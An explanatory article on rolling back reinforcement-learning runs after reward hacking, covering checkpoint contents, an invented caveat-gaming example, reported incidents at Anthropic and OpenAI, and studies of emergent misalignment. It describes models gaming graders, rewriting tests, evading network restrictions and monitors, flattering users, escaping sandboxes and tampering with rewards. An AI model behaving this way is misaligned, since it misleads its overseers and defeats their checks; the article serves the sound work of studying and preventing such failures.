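# Rolling back a training run after reward hacking: when to save, and how far back to go

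## What does rolling back a training run restore?

Companies train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An RL run can last for weeks. The training software periodically saves the state of the run to disk as a checkpoint. Rolling back a run means stopping it, loading an earlier checkpoint and training again from there.

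Engineers mostly use checkpoints to recover from hardware failures, but they can also roll back a run in response to reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies the term to a model that tricks its training process and collects reward for tasks it has not done. A developer who discovers this in the middle of a run wants the model as it was before it learned the trick. A rollback restores the model's weights, along with much of the surrounding training state if it was saved. It also restores the flaw in the reward, which was there from the start, and it cannot recall anything that left the run after the checkpoint.

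### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which may be a single answer from a chat model or dozens of turns in which a coding model reads files, edits them and runs commands. A training step scores a batch of rollouts and uses the scores to update the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

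Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, works through one step for a chat model with 70 billion weights. The policy answers 128 prompts. A reward model, which is a second network that grades answers, scores each one. The software then compares the policy's probabilities with those of a frozen earlier copy, the reference policy, and subtracts a penalty for drift:

reward = score − 0.05 × (average KL divergence per token)

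KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, so the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), goes over the batch four times, updating the weights as it goes. It then discards the batch, and the policy generates new answers. A pretraining step takes seconds, but *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RL step takes minutes or even hours, because generating rollouts is slow.

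The score is often a sum of reward components, such as one for passing tests and one for a well-written report. The algorithm compares this total with an expected score. An attempt counts as good if it beats the expected score, and the margin is its advantage. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common relative of PPO, the policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and the expected score is the average score of those attempts.

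### How a flaw gets reinforced

The coding run in this example is invented, as are all its numbers. The reward is the share of tests passed plus a score for honest reporting. Another language model, the judge, gives that score after reading the policy's report on its own work. The judge gives a higher score to reports that include a sentence such as "some edge cases may remain untested", whether or not it is true, because it makes the report look candid.

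Each step has 256 rollouts, eight attempts at each of 32 problems. Suppose all eight attempts at one problem pass the tests, seven of their reports get 0.5 for honesty, and the one that happens to end with the caveat gets 0.9. The average honesty mark is 0.55. The attempt with the caveat has an advantage of +0.35 and the others have −0.05 each, so the update makes the caveat more likely and plain reports less likely. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of rewards within the group. In those versions, a lone caveat gets an advantage of about 2.5 even if the judge prefers it only slightly, provided the rewards for the eight attempts don't differ for any other reason.

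The next batch contains a few more caveats, and those get reinforced in turn. walkinglabs' *Appendix A*, a teaching guide to debugging RL, contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where a bad batch usually spoils one update; in RL, a bad policy collects bad data, which trains a worse policy. The habit also doesn't correct itself, because once all eight attempts include the caveat, it no longer makes their rewards differ, and comparing them doesn't train the policy to drop it.

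The invented judge closely resembles a real case. In a run that Anthropic rolled back in February 2026, the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted known biases in rewards of this kind and reproduced the hacking under controlled conditions. Models also game rewards that don't come from a judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that coding agents write the expected test outputs directly into their programs or copy a reference solution.

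Such behaviour can start out very rare, and *SimHack* (2026) describes RL as able to discover rare hacks and then amplify them rapidly. The invented run does the same:

| Step | Exploitation rate | Exploiting rollouts expected among 256 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | below 0.1% | fewer than 0.3 | checkpoint |
| 580 | 0.1% | 0.3 | onset |
| 600 | 1% | 2.6 | checkpoint |
| 640 | 50% | 128 | |
| 650 | between 50% and 91% | 128 to 233 | checkpoint |
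| 660 | 91% | 233 | developers stop the run |

The exploitation rate is the share of rollouts that use the exploit. Onset is the step at which this rate first passes a threshold, so it depends on the threshold chosen, which is 0.1% in this run. The run was stopped 80 steps after onset, and this gap is the detection delay. Checkpoints are saved every 50 steps. A checkpoint from before onset counts as clean, though it may still have a tendency to exploit that is too weak to measure. By this definition, the checkpoint at step 550 is clean and the one at step 600 is not, although someone who sampled a handful of rollouts at step 600 would probably see nothing wrong.

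The odds of a caveat grow about tenfold every 20 steps in this run, passing through 1 to 999, 1 to 99, evens and 10 to 1. Real curves may be less regular, but the general shape explains why developers catch an exploit late, since there is almost nothing to see during the first quarter of the detection delay.

### The order of work

1. Stop the run, and keep its logs and rollouts. In the example this happens at step 660.
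2. Confirm that the behaviour is an exploit. Real honesty would raise the honesty mark too, so somebody has to check the caveats against the code.
3. Date the onset: step 580, at a threshold of 0.1%.
4. Find the faulty component. The tests are sound and the judge is not.
5. Choose the rollback point, the checkpoint from which training will resume. The latest clean one is step 550.
6. Repair the reward, and try the repaired version on the exploiting rollouts already in hand.
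7. Resume, and watch for the same exploit.

It is better to stop a run before being sure, because a false alarm leaves the hardware idle for some hours, while continuing may delete the checkpoint needed for the rollback. OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing*, a manual page for an open-source RL framework, describes a cap on the number of checkpoints kept, with the oldest deleted to make room. With a cap of two, the invented run would have lost its step 550 checkpoint as soon as it saved the one at step 650.

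The team dates the onset before searching for the faulty component because it needs the date to know which rollouts to compare. Once the team knows that the exploit is a stock caveat, it can search older rollouts for that wording and may find that the onset was earlier than step 580. It has to correct the date before it chooses a rollback point. If the team resumes training before it repairs the judge, it will spend 110 steps of training and get the same caveats again.

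### What a full checkpoint holds

AReaL is another open-source framework. According to its manual page, *Checkpointing*, its recovery checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer's state together with the learning-rate schedule, the states of the random-number generators, the position in the dataset and the step counters. *PAST* (2026), a method that trains a student model and a teacher model together, has a longer list. Its checkpoints hold both models' trained parts and record the version of the base model, the tokenizer, the verifier that checks answers and the full configuration. Any of these items can be missing or come from the wrong step. For a rollback, an item from the wrong step is usually worse than a missing one, because the later state contains the exploit.

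A rollback needs to restore the weights on both the machines that train and the machines that generate rollouts, since large runs keep at least one set on each. Chen and colleagues warn that if only the trainer goes back, the two sides hold different weights and the results suffer. In the invented run, a trainer at step 550 would receive rollouts from generators still at step 660. Nine in ten of those rollouts would contain caveats, so the trainer would start learning the exploit from its first batch. The fix is routine. Prime Intellect, which publishes its own RL training software, has the restarted system reload the correct weights into the generators.

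A rollback can also restore the optimizer's state, but not all systems do this. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients (the directions in which the updates have been pushing) and of their squares. Without these averages, a resumed run can show large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats them as essential. The software in *LLMZero* (2026) deliberately loads only the weights, so that it can change the batch size or learning rate at each restart without inheriting momentum from the old settings. This conflicts less with the other two papers than it seems to, because *LLMZero* aims to change a run's course rather than continue it exactly.

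For a rollback after reward hacking, the averages saved at step 550 are the natural choice because they come from gradients before onset. Resetting them to zero is an acceptable second choice. Combining weights from step 550 with averages from step 660 is best avoided, because the later averages point towards more caveats. At Adam's usual setting of 0.9, the old direction loses a tenth of its influence with each update, so it takes the first 22 updates of the resumed run to fall below a tenth of its original strength.

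Losing the learning-rate schedule does more obvious harm. The schedule sets how large each update can be, normally based on the step number. If the step counter restarts at zero, a model well into training may get the large updates meant for the beginning. If the counter stays at 660 after a rollback to step 550, the learning rate will be slightly off, which rarely matters much. The same applies to other quantities that change during a run, such as a self-adjusting drift penalty.

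OpenRLHF saves the position in the data so that a resumed run doesn't repeat tasks it has already trained on. If the position is lost, the run starts over from the first task. If a rollback restores the weights from step 550 but keeps the position from step 660, the run skips the tasks from steps 551 to 660, including those the model solved honestly, even though the rollback erased what it learned from them.

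If the random-number generators are restored as well, a run can repeat itself almost exactly. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of RL for coding agents, a run resumed from a checkpoint reproduced the next step of the original. In *SOLAR* (2026), a system that sets the learning rate during pretraining, researchers forced an eightfold jump in the rate and then restored the earlier state. With the same data samples, the run returned to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the reference path. One reproduced step is weak evidence that a run would reproduce 110, and *SOLAR* concerns pretraining, where there are no language-model rollouts to regenerate. An exact replay is what an engineer wants after a hardware fault. After reward hacking it is useful mainly for diagnosis, because replaying the run with the same reward leads to the same exploit. Losing the random states doesn't damage the model, but it makes it harder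 to tell whether a better second attempt came from the repair or from luck.

The reference policy often stays fixed for a whole run, so a checkpoint may record only which model it is. This makes it easy to restore the wrong one. Suppose the restart script uses the most recent policy, from step 660, as the reference. The drift penalty then discourages the restored model from differing from a model that adds caveats nine times in ten, which pushes it towards the exploit. If the run occasionally updates its reference, the restart needs the version that was in use at step 550.

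PPO runs usually also train a critic, a network that predicts how much reward to expect. *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training*, from the open-source framework verl, shows the critic and the policy saved in separate folders, so a careless restore can load one without the other. If the policy is rolled back but the critic stays at step 660, the critic has already learned to predict the rewards that caveats earn. A plain, honest report then scores below its prediction, and the update discourages such reports. Many implementations shift the advantages in each batch to average zero, which removes only part of the error.

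If a reward model trains alongside the policy, developers have to choose whether to roll it back too. Restoring it to step 550 discards any corrections made since then, which they may want to keep. In *SOLAR*, a small controller learns by RL while the main model trains. After a failure, the software restores only the main model, so the controller keeps the update the failure triggered. The risk of keeping the reward model from step 660 is that it has learned from hundreds of reports with caveats and now scores them even higher, so developers have to test it before deciding. A fixed judge doesn't require this choice, and developers use the checkpoint's record of it to identify the faulty version, not to restore it.

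That leaves the rollout buffer, which holds scored attempts until the trainer uses them. In Roitman's account of PPO, the buffer fills, the trainer makes a few passes over it, and the software clears it, so a run that stops between steps should have nothing left over. But many large runs are asynchronous. They keep generating rollouts while the trainer works, so some are always being generated or waiting to be used. Other kinds of RL keep a replay buffer and reuse old attempts indefinitely.

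A buffer that survives the rollback can undo it. Take one group of eight from step 660, with seven caveats at 0.9 and one plain report at 0.5. The plain report has an advantage of −0.35, so the trainer pushes plain reports down, and PPO's safeguard fails to stop it. PPO weights each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. The policy at step 660 wrote plain reports about 9% of the time and the restored policy writes them nearly always, a ratio of about 11. PPO limits that ratio when the advantage is positive but not when it is negative, so the push against plain reporting comes out about eleven times as strong as it would from a fresh attempt. (PPO computes the ratio token by token, so the figure is only a rough guide, but the direction holds.)

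Developers can solve this by emptying the rollout buffer. *PAST* discards partial rollouts on resuming, and *SOLAR* discards stale ones. Developers who want to keep some rollouts need to label each one with the policy version that generated it, which walkinglabs recommends for other reasons. They can then delete every rollout generated after step 550.

All of this assumes that a full checkpoint from step 550 exists, and it may not. Full checkpoints are several times larger than the weights alone, so developers keep fewer of them. AReaL overwrites its recovery checkpoint at each save but keeps the weights-only copies that it exports for evaluation. With such a setup, the invented run would reach step 660 with one full checkpoint, from step 650, when more than half of the rollouts already used the exploit. To go back further, the developers would have to resume from weights alone, as in *LLMZero*.

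### What a rollback cannot undo

A coding model in training runs commands whose effects are not in the checkpoint. Some of these effects stay in the sandbox where the model edits and runs code. Chen and colleagues' system keeps the sandbox outside the machines that generate rollouts, so that work in progress survives a crash. That work would also survive a rollback. If the policy altered a test file or left a finished solution in a shared cache, the restored policy could find either one unless someone rebuilds the sandbox.

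A model's actions can also affect systems outside the training run. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These happened during evaluations, not in a run that anyone rolled back, but rolling back a training run wouldn't reverse changes to such systems, because a checkpoint of the model doesn't contain the state of someone else's server.

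Data is harder to trace. Developers often reuse good rollouts from one model to train another, and they tend to select them by reward, which is also high for exploits. If the exploitation rate in the invented run follows a smooth curve, about 5,300 of the 20,480 rollouts between onset and the stop contain the stock caveat, and a filter for high reward would favour them. A second model that learned the caveat from those examples would still use it after the first is rolled back. To remove it, the developers would have to know which steps the examples came from and retrain the second model without them.

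Copies of the model may also be in use by the time anyone notices the reward hacking. verl lets developers attach code that runs after every save, for example to upload the checkpoint, enter it in a registry of models or start an evaluation. In the invented run, such code could have uploaded the checkpoints from steps 600 and 650 before the stop at 660. Loading step 550 on the training machines doesn't change those copies or any models other teams have fine-tuned from them, which stay in use until someone finds and withdraws them.

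## When have developers rolled back a run because of reward hacking?

The best-documented rollback for reward hacking was in February 2026, when Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later released to a small number of partners. In several other cases of faulty rewards, developers describe a repair, a freeze or a withdrawn product, but don't mention returning a run to an earlier checkpoint.

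### Three days of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described the rollback six months later, in a post of 31 August 2026. Two habits had revealed the problem. The model piled up caveats to earn the honesty reward, and it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies.

The notes were reasonable at first, because some of the training environments (each a task with its tools and scoring code) had prompts that included a reviewer. The model then carried the habit over to tasks that never mentioned one. There, the notes were a good warning sign, because anyone reading the transcript can see that a message to a nonexistent reader has no honest purpose. Caveats are harder to judge, because a truthful report often needs a few.

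Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour, and it changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again. In the body of the post, Anthropic doesn't say how often it saved checkpoints, how long it took to detect the behaviour, how much compute the rollback used, how common the behaviour had become, or whether the notes and caveats came back.

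The three days still limit how long the detection delay could have been. A rollback discards the delay plus the gap between the checkpoint and onset. In the invented run from the previous section, the 110 lost steps were 80 steps of delay and a gap of 30. If Anthropic's checkpoint was clean, the delay was under three days. If the company also saved once a day and chose the latest clean checkpoint, the delay was between two and three days, but if it went further back to be safe, the delay could have been a few hours. Converting this into steps is guesswork, since three days is 432 steps at ten minutes a step and 36 at two hours a step.

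The nearest published cost figures come from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), RL on the larger of its two new models cost $2.6 million and used thousands of GPUs in a single run. If a run with that budget lasted 30 days (an assumption), three days of it would cost about $260,000. Repeating those days would cost the same again, because the restored policy needs new rollouts and new grades as well as more training. Xiaomi spent 43.8% of the money on generating rollouts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on grading. Anthropic's costs may have been very different.

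*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August post, attributes the small loss to gradual onset. It argues that such behaviours have so far built up slowly during training, so a developer who watches continuously can revert quickly, and that this may not hold for later models. This is an opinion about a handful of public cases, but the worry is reasonable. A sudden onset would be easier to date, though the model might do more harm before anyone stopped the run.

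### What the Mythos Preview documents add

Anthropic published two long documents about the model in the spring, which give a little evidence on whether the behaviour returned. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, Anthropic judged that it had "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview. So the rollback didn't leave a model free of reward hacking, whatever its effect on the notes and caveats.

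The other document is the system card, a developer's public account of how it tested a model. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process, had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize them and score how concerning they were, and gave the results to researchers. The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut a task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The listed findings don't include notes to a reviewer or surplus caveats. This is weak evidence that those habits did not return, because the list is a selection and the review pools different stages of training, so it can't show whether a habit disappeared after a rollback.

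In a small number of episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work without writing any of this in its scratchpad. This is similar to the February behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't connect it with the notes to the reviewer, and it isn't proof that the notes had returned.

According to the risk update, when Anthropic detects reward hacks during RL, it also works to understand the root cause and patch it, for instance by correcting a reward signal. That description doesn't include going back to a checkpoint. Early versions of the same model, one of which staff began using on 24 February, had another problem. They sometimes took reckless actions, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. For this problem, Anthropic instead added environments that provoke and penalize the behaviour. In some, the misbehaviour has already happened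 when the task begins, and the model has to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

Anthropic dates the rollback only to February, so the version released to staff on the 24th could have come from training before the three discarded days, from those days, or from the resumed run. If it came from the discarded days, staff were using a model from training that Anthropic threw away, though the dates don't show whether Anthropic decided to roll back before or after the internal release.

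### Flaws found late

Anthropic caught the February problem within days, but with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it didn't detect a tendency to hack rewards until late in training. The company doesn't report rolling back that run. It says its work on monitoring tools began with this model. That work started with a handful of classifiers (programs that sort transcripts by type of behaviour) and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

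When reward hacking is discovered late, a rollback means repeating much more training. If it starts in the first week of a four-week run and nobody notices until the last day, going back to a clean checkpoint means repeating at least three weeks. The clean checkpoint may also have been deleted by then.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a coding error at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people liked least. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the error only after the run had finished. This wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the model was following a reversed reward rather than exploiting a loophole. Returning to an earlier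 checkpoint from the run wouldn't have helped, because the error had been in the code from the first step. The remedy was to correct the sign and train again from the original model.

### Accidental training on the chain of thought

Another late discovery concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep this text from affecting the reward. If a grader penalizes a model for writing out plans to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing them while continuing to cheat.

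Anthropic found that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The error occurred only in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes this as one of several incidents. It cites a separate and much smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The chain of thought of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

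Redwood argues that somebody inspecting the exact input to the reward in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples would include about eight affected episodes, and the chance of including none is about 1 in 4,000. But the inspector has to know what to look for, and Redwood suspects that this was part of the problem. The same check would have been almost useless for the smaller error, since 100 samples would have less than a 1% chance of including a single case. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which a program changes only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

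Neither Anthropic nor Redwood reports a rollback in describing these errors. Anthropic says it is uncertain how far the error influenced the reasoning of the final Mythos Preview model, which suggests that it kept at least some of the affected training.

There may have been no good checkpoint to return to. The error was faulty code in certain environments, and if those environments were used from the start of RL, every later checkpoint would contain some of its effects. The small Opus 4.6 error would have been easier to undo because it came so late. Even so, restoring a checkpoint might not remove all the effects. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview at an early stage on transcripts from previous models, and Redwood warns that a model can partly inherit a habit of obscured reasoning from such transcripts.

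### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less worrying habit, in which its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. An internal analysis found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate per response was nearly eighty times that of everything else. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

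That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the style had spread beyond the prompt, much as the notes to the reviewer spread to tasks without a reviewer. The data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating examples, also included model outputs containing the words.

OpenAI removed the faulty reward signal, filtered creature words out of its training data and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed its references to goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt to suppress them. OpenAI doesn't mention rolling back or restarting GPT-5.5.

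This was a sensible way to save effort, since mentioning goblins too often is a minor problem. A rollback within RL might not have worked anyway, because OpenAI found many examples with the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning normally comes before RL, and if it did here, even the first RL checkpoint would already have learned from those examples. To remove the habit at its source, OpenAI would have had to repeat the fine-tuning with cleaner data.

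### The April 2026 freeze

Two months after its rollback, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide on every one that the automated review flagged. The chain-of-thought errors added to the pressure. Anthropic traced them to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, and found other accumulated problems in the same code.

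During the freeze, one group rebuilt this software while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic introduced a common specification for rewards and environments and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before being used in another training run. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix.

That figure also covers environments flagged for broken tasks and misconfiguration, so it doesn't show that models were exploiting a tenth of the environments. It is still a high proportion for environments already in use. If each training step drew 32 problems at random from a pool in which one in ten came from a flawed environment, about 97% of steps would include at least one flawed problem. A developer in that position could go back to before a particular exploit took hold, but could hardly find a stretch of training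 free of flawed tasks.

The freeze was also an incomplete repair. Anthropic says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and that other flawed environments escaped detection. A freeze gives people time to repair the tasks and rewards, but it does not undo what the model has already learned. The same is true of the pause that Anthropic placed on its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

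### Withdrawing a released model

Software companies also say "rollback" when they replace a faulty release with the previous one. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 25 April, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by the next day the company had finished the withdrawal for free users and expected to finish it for paying users within hours.

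The reward did cause the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of answers that please them, so the model could earn a better score by being agreeable instead of useful. OpenAI had also set aside reports from expert testers about the model's behaviour.

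OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, but that interval is unrelated to how much training it discarded. To restore the earlier GPT-4o, OpenAI needed only the weights of a version it had already released. It wasn't resuming a training run, so it didn't need the optimizer's state or to know when the sycophancy began. The withdrawal protected users quickly but didn't change the balance of rewards, which OpenAI still had to correct before training another update.

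## Why go back instead of fixing the reward and carrying on?

After repairing a faulty reward, developers can carry on from the latest weights, keeping everything the policy has learned and relying on the repaired reward to train the exploit away. They can also go back to a clean checkpoint, which removes the updates that taught the exploit, along with whatever else those updates taught. Carrying on often takes less compute. The main argument for going back is that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour well beyond the exploited task, and the repaired reward may not correct those changes.

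### What carrying on saves

In the invented run, going back from step 660 to step 550 means repeating 110 steps. Suppose the developers carry on instead, with a judge that penalizes unfounded caveats as strongly as the old one rewarded them. If the odds of a caveat drop as fast as they rose, tenfold every 20 steps, the exploitation rate falls to 0.1% after 80 steps. The model also keeps learning to code during those steps, so it ends with 740 steps of practice, while a run restarted from step 550 would have had 630 after the same 80 steps.

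The repaired judge has to mark unfounded caveats down, because merely ceasing to reward them gives the policy no reason to drop them. It also needs some plain reports for comparison. At step 660, when the exploitation rate is 91%, about 47% of the groups of eight attempts contain only reports with caveats, so roughly half the groups can still be used to train the policy to drop them. At 99%, only 8% of the groups could. The later developers stop a run, the harder it is to carry on, although they can add plain reports from an older checkpoint to the training data.

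Some evidence suggests that further training reduces reward hacking. Anthropic found that environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce both hacking and the pursuit of reward for its own sake, though its summary gives no figures. An earlier Anthropic experiment, from 2024, had more mixed results. Models that had learned to game simple tasks went on to tamper with their own reward. Retraining substantially reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it, and training the models to be harmless made no significant difference.

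### What a repaired reward can miss

As caveats become rare, the repaired judge has fewer of them to mark down. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one batch of 256 rollouts in four contains a caveat. On the invented run's growth curve, the policy at step 550 produced caveats about a thirtieth as often. If a later environment happened to reward caveats again, the policy at 0.1% would reach an exploitation rate of 50% in 60 steps, and the policy from step 550 would take 90. So the exploit would return sooner after carrying on than after going back, though not much sooner in this example.

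A more serious problem is that a repaired reward can only change behaviour that the scoring detects. OpenAI's alignment blog describes reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Under a repaired reward, a reward-seeking model and an honest one may behave identically, since honest work now earns the most. They would differ only when the reward-seeking model encountered another flawed grader, or believed that it had. The notes that Claude Mythos Preview wrote to an absent reviewer could be a mild sign of this tendency, although Anthropic describes them only as an undesirable generalization.

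How much weight this deserves depends on whether reward hacking really does spread in this way.

### Evidence that hacking changes other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested this at Anthropic. They told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents. They then trained the models with RL on vulnerable coding environments from the company's production training. One cheat ended the program before any test could run. Another redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

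As the models learned to cheat, their scores on separate tests of misalignment rose. They reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged safety research. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training produces bad behaviour across a broad range of situations. One hypothesis is that a model trained to do things it regards as bad comes to treat itself as a bad model.

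After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. More varied safety training worked better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it. If a developer carries on, good results on the usual tests are therefore weak evidence that the safety training has worked.

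Two groups have tried to reproduce the effect with open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The system prompt described the available cheats. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The five runs without countermeasures scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale covering scenarios such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system and framing a colleague for a regulatory violation. Models trained on a patched version of the same environment scored lower.

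This supports going back, because a checkpoint from before the cheating would also predate the rise in misalignment. But Jose and Stastny didn't test whether the misalignment would have persisted if training had continued with a sound reward. Their training was also unusually concentrated, with 24 steps on problems where cheating was almost the only way to earn reward.

The other group, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found weaker results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They studied four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models cheated consistently, but misalignment varied widely between models and tests. In one of the worst runs, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but scored 5.5% or less on each of the other three tests. A comparison run in which cheating was impossible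 also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so not all of the rise in this model can be attributed to hacking.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorized three cheats instead of learning a general habit of looking for cheats. If so, learning to add a stock caveat to reports might generalize less than learning many different exploits. This hasn't been settled, but developers have reason to check how varied the exploits were before deciding how far to distrust the model.

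Anthropic's next experiment used much more variety, training a model the size of its Opus line on 80 real RL environments. Either a model had exploited the environment in at least one actual run, or a quality review had found it exploitable. Anthropic then put the trained model in simulations of recent security incidents, with another language model generating the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, some belonging to third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

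However, the trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, so its bad behaviour spread less widely than in the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Narrower misbehaviour is harder to catch, because a routine evaluation may contain nothing that provokes it. A developer who carried on training after a less extreme case of hacking would have the same difficulty showing that the model had recovered.

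These experiments involved heavy exposure to hacking. A model that spends a few days of a long run adding needless caveats has learned something much milder than a model trained throughout on 80 exploitable environments. The experiments don't establish how much exposure it takes before the effects spread, or whether there is a threshold.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) offers a hint about timing from a small series of checkpoints. The researchers asked models saved at several points during the UK AI Security Institute's training to write code with a software library of their choice. The prompt also contained an irrelevant remark about a library, such as a complaint about how its maintainers treated contributors. When the remark changed the model's choice, a monitor judged whether the influence was visible in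 the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Checkpoint | Share of influenced choices the monitor detected |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters | before RL | 75% |
| | step 20 | 75% |
| | step 100 | 42% |
| | step 480 | 50% |
| | step 1,000 | 33% |
| | step 1,200 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | before RL | 88% |
| | step 400 | 92% |

If hacking did make a model's reasoning less informative, developers who carried on would lose one of their main ways to check whether the repair worked. But Duzan and Cooper Stickland call the Olmo trend "suggestive rather than conclusive", because each checkpoint supplied few cases, and the larger model showed no decline. The series also has no matching run without reward hacking, so RL in general may have caused the change.

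### Why a suppressed exploit can return

The model may also retain more of the original exploit than the exploit's rate suggests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the function that tested their code. The models earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test, and the prompt contained no instruction to cheat.

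From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in a large share of their attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models largely gave up rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, but these were too hard for them, so they earned little reward. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail. Both models followed this pattern with each of five random seeds.

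Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, and the lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The models therefore seem to have returned to cheating because honest reward was scarce.

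Nobody repaired the reward during this experiment, and the cheating declined because it wasn't working. The result therefore doesn't show that exploits return after a good repair. But someone who had looked only at steps 10 to 25 could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away by itself. The same could happen after a partial repair, especially where the remaining tasks are too difficult for the policy to earn much reward honestly.

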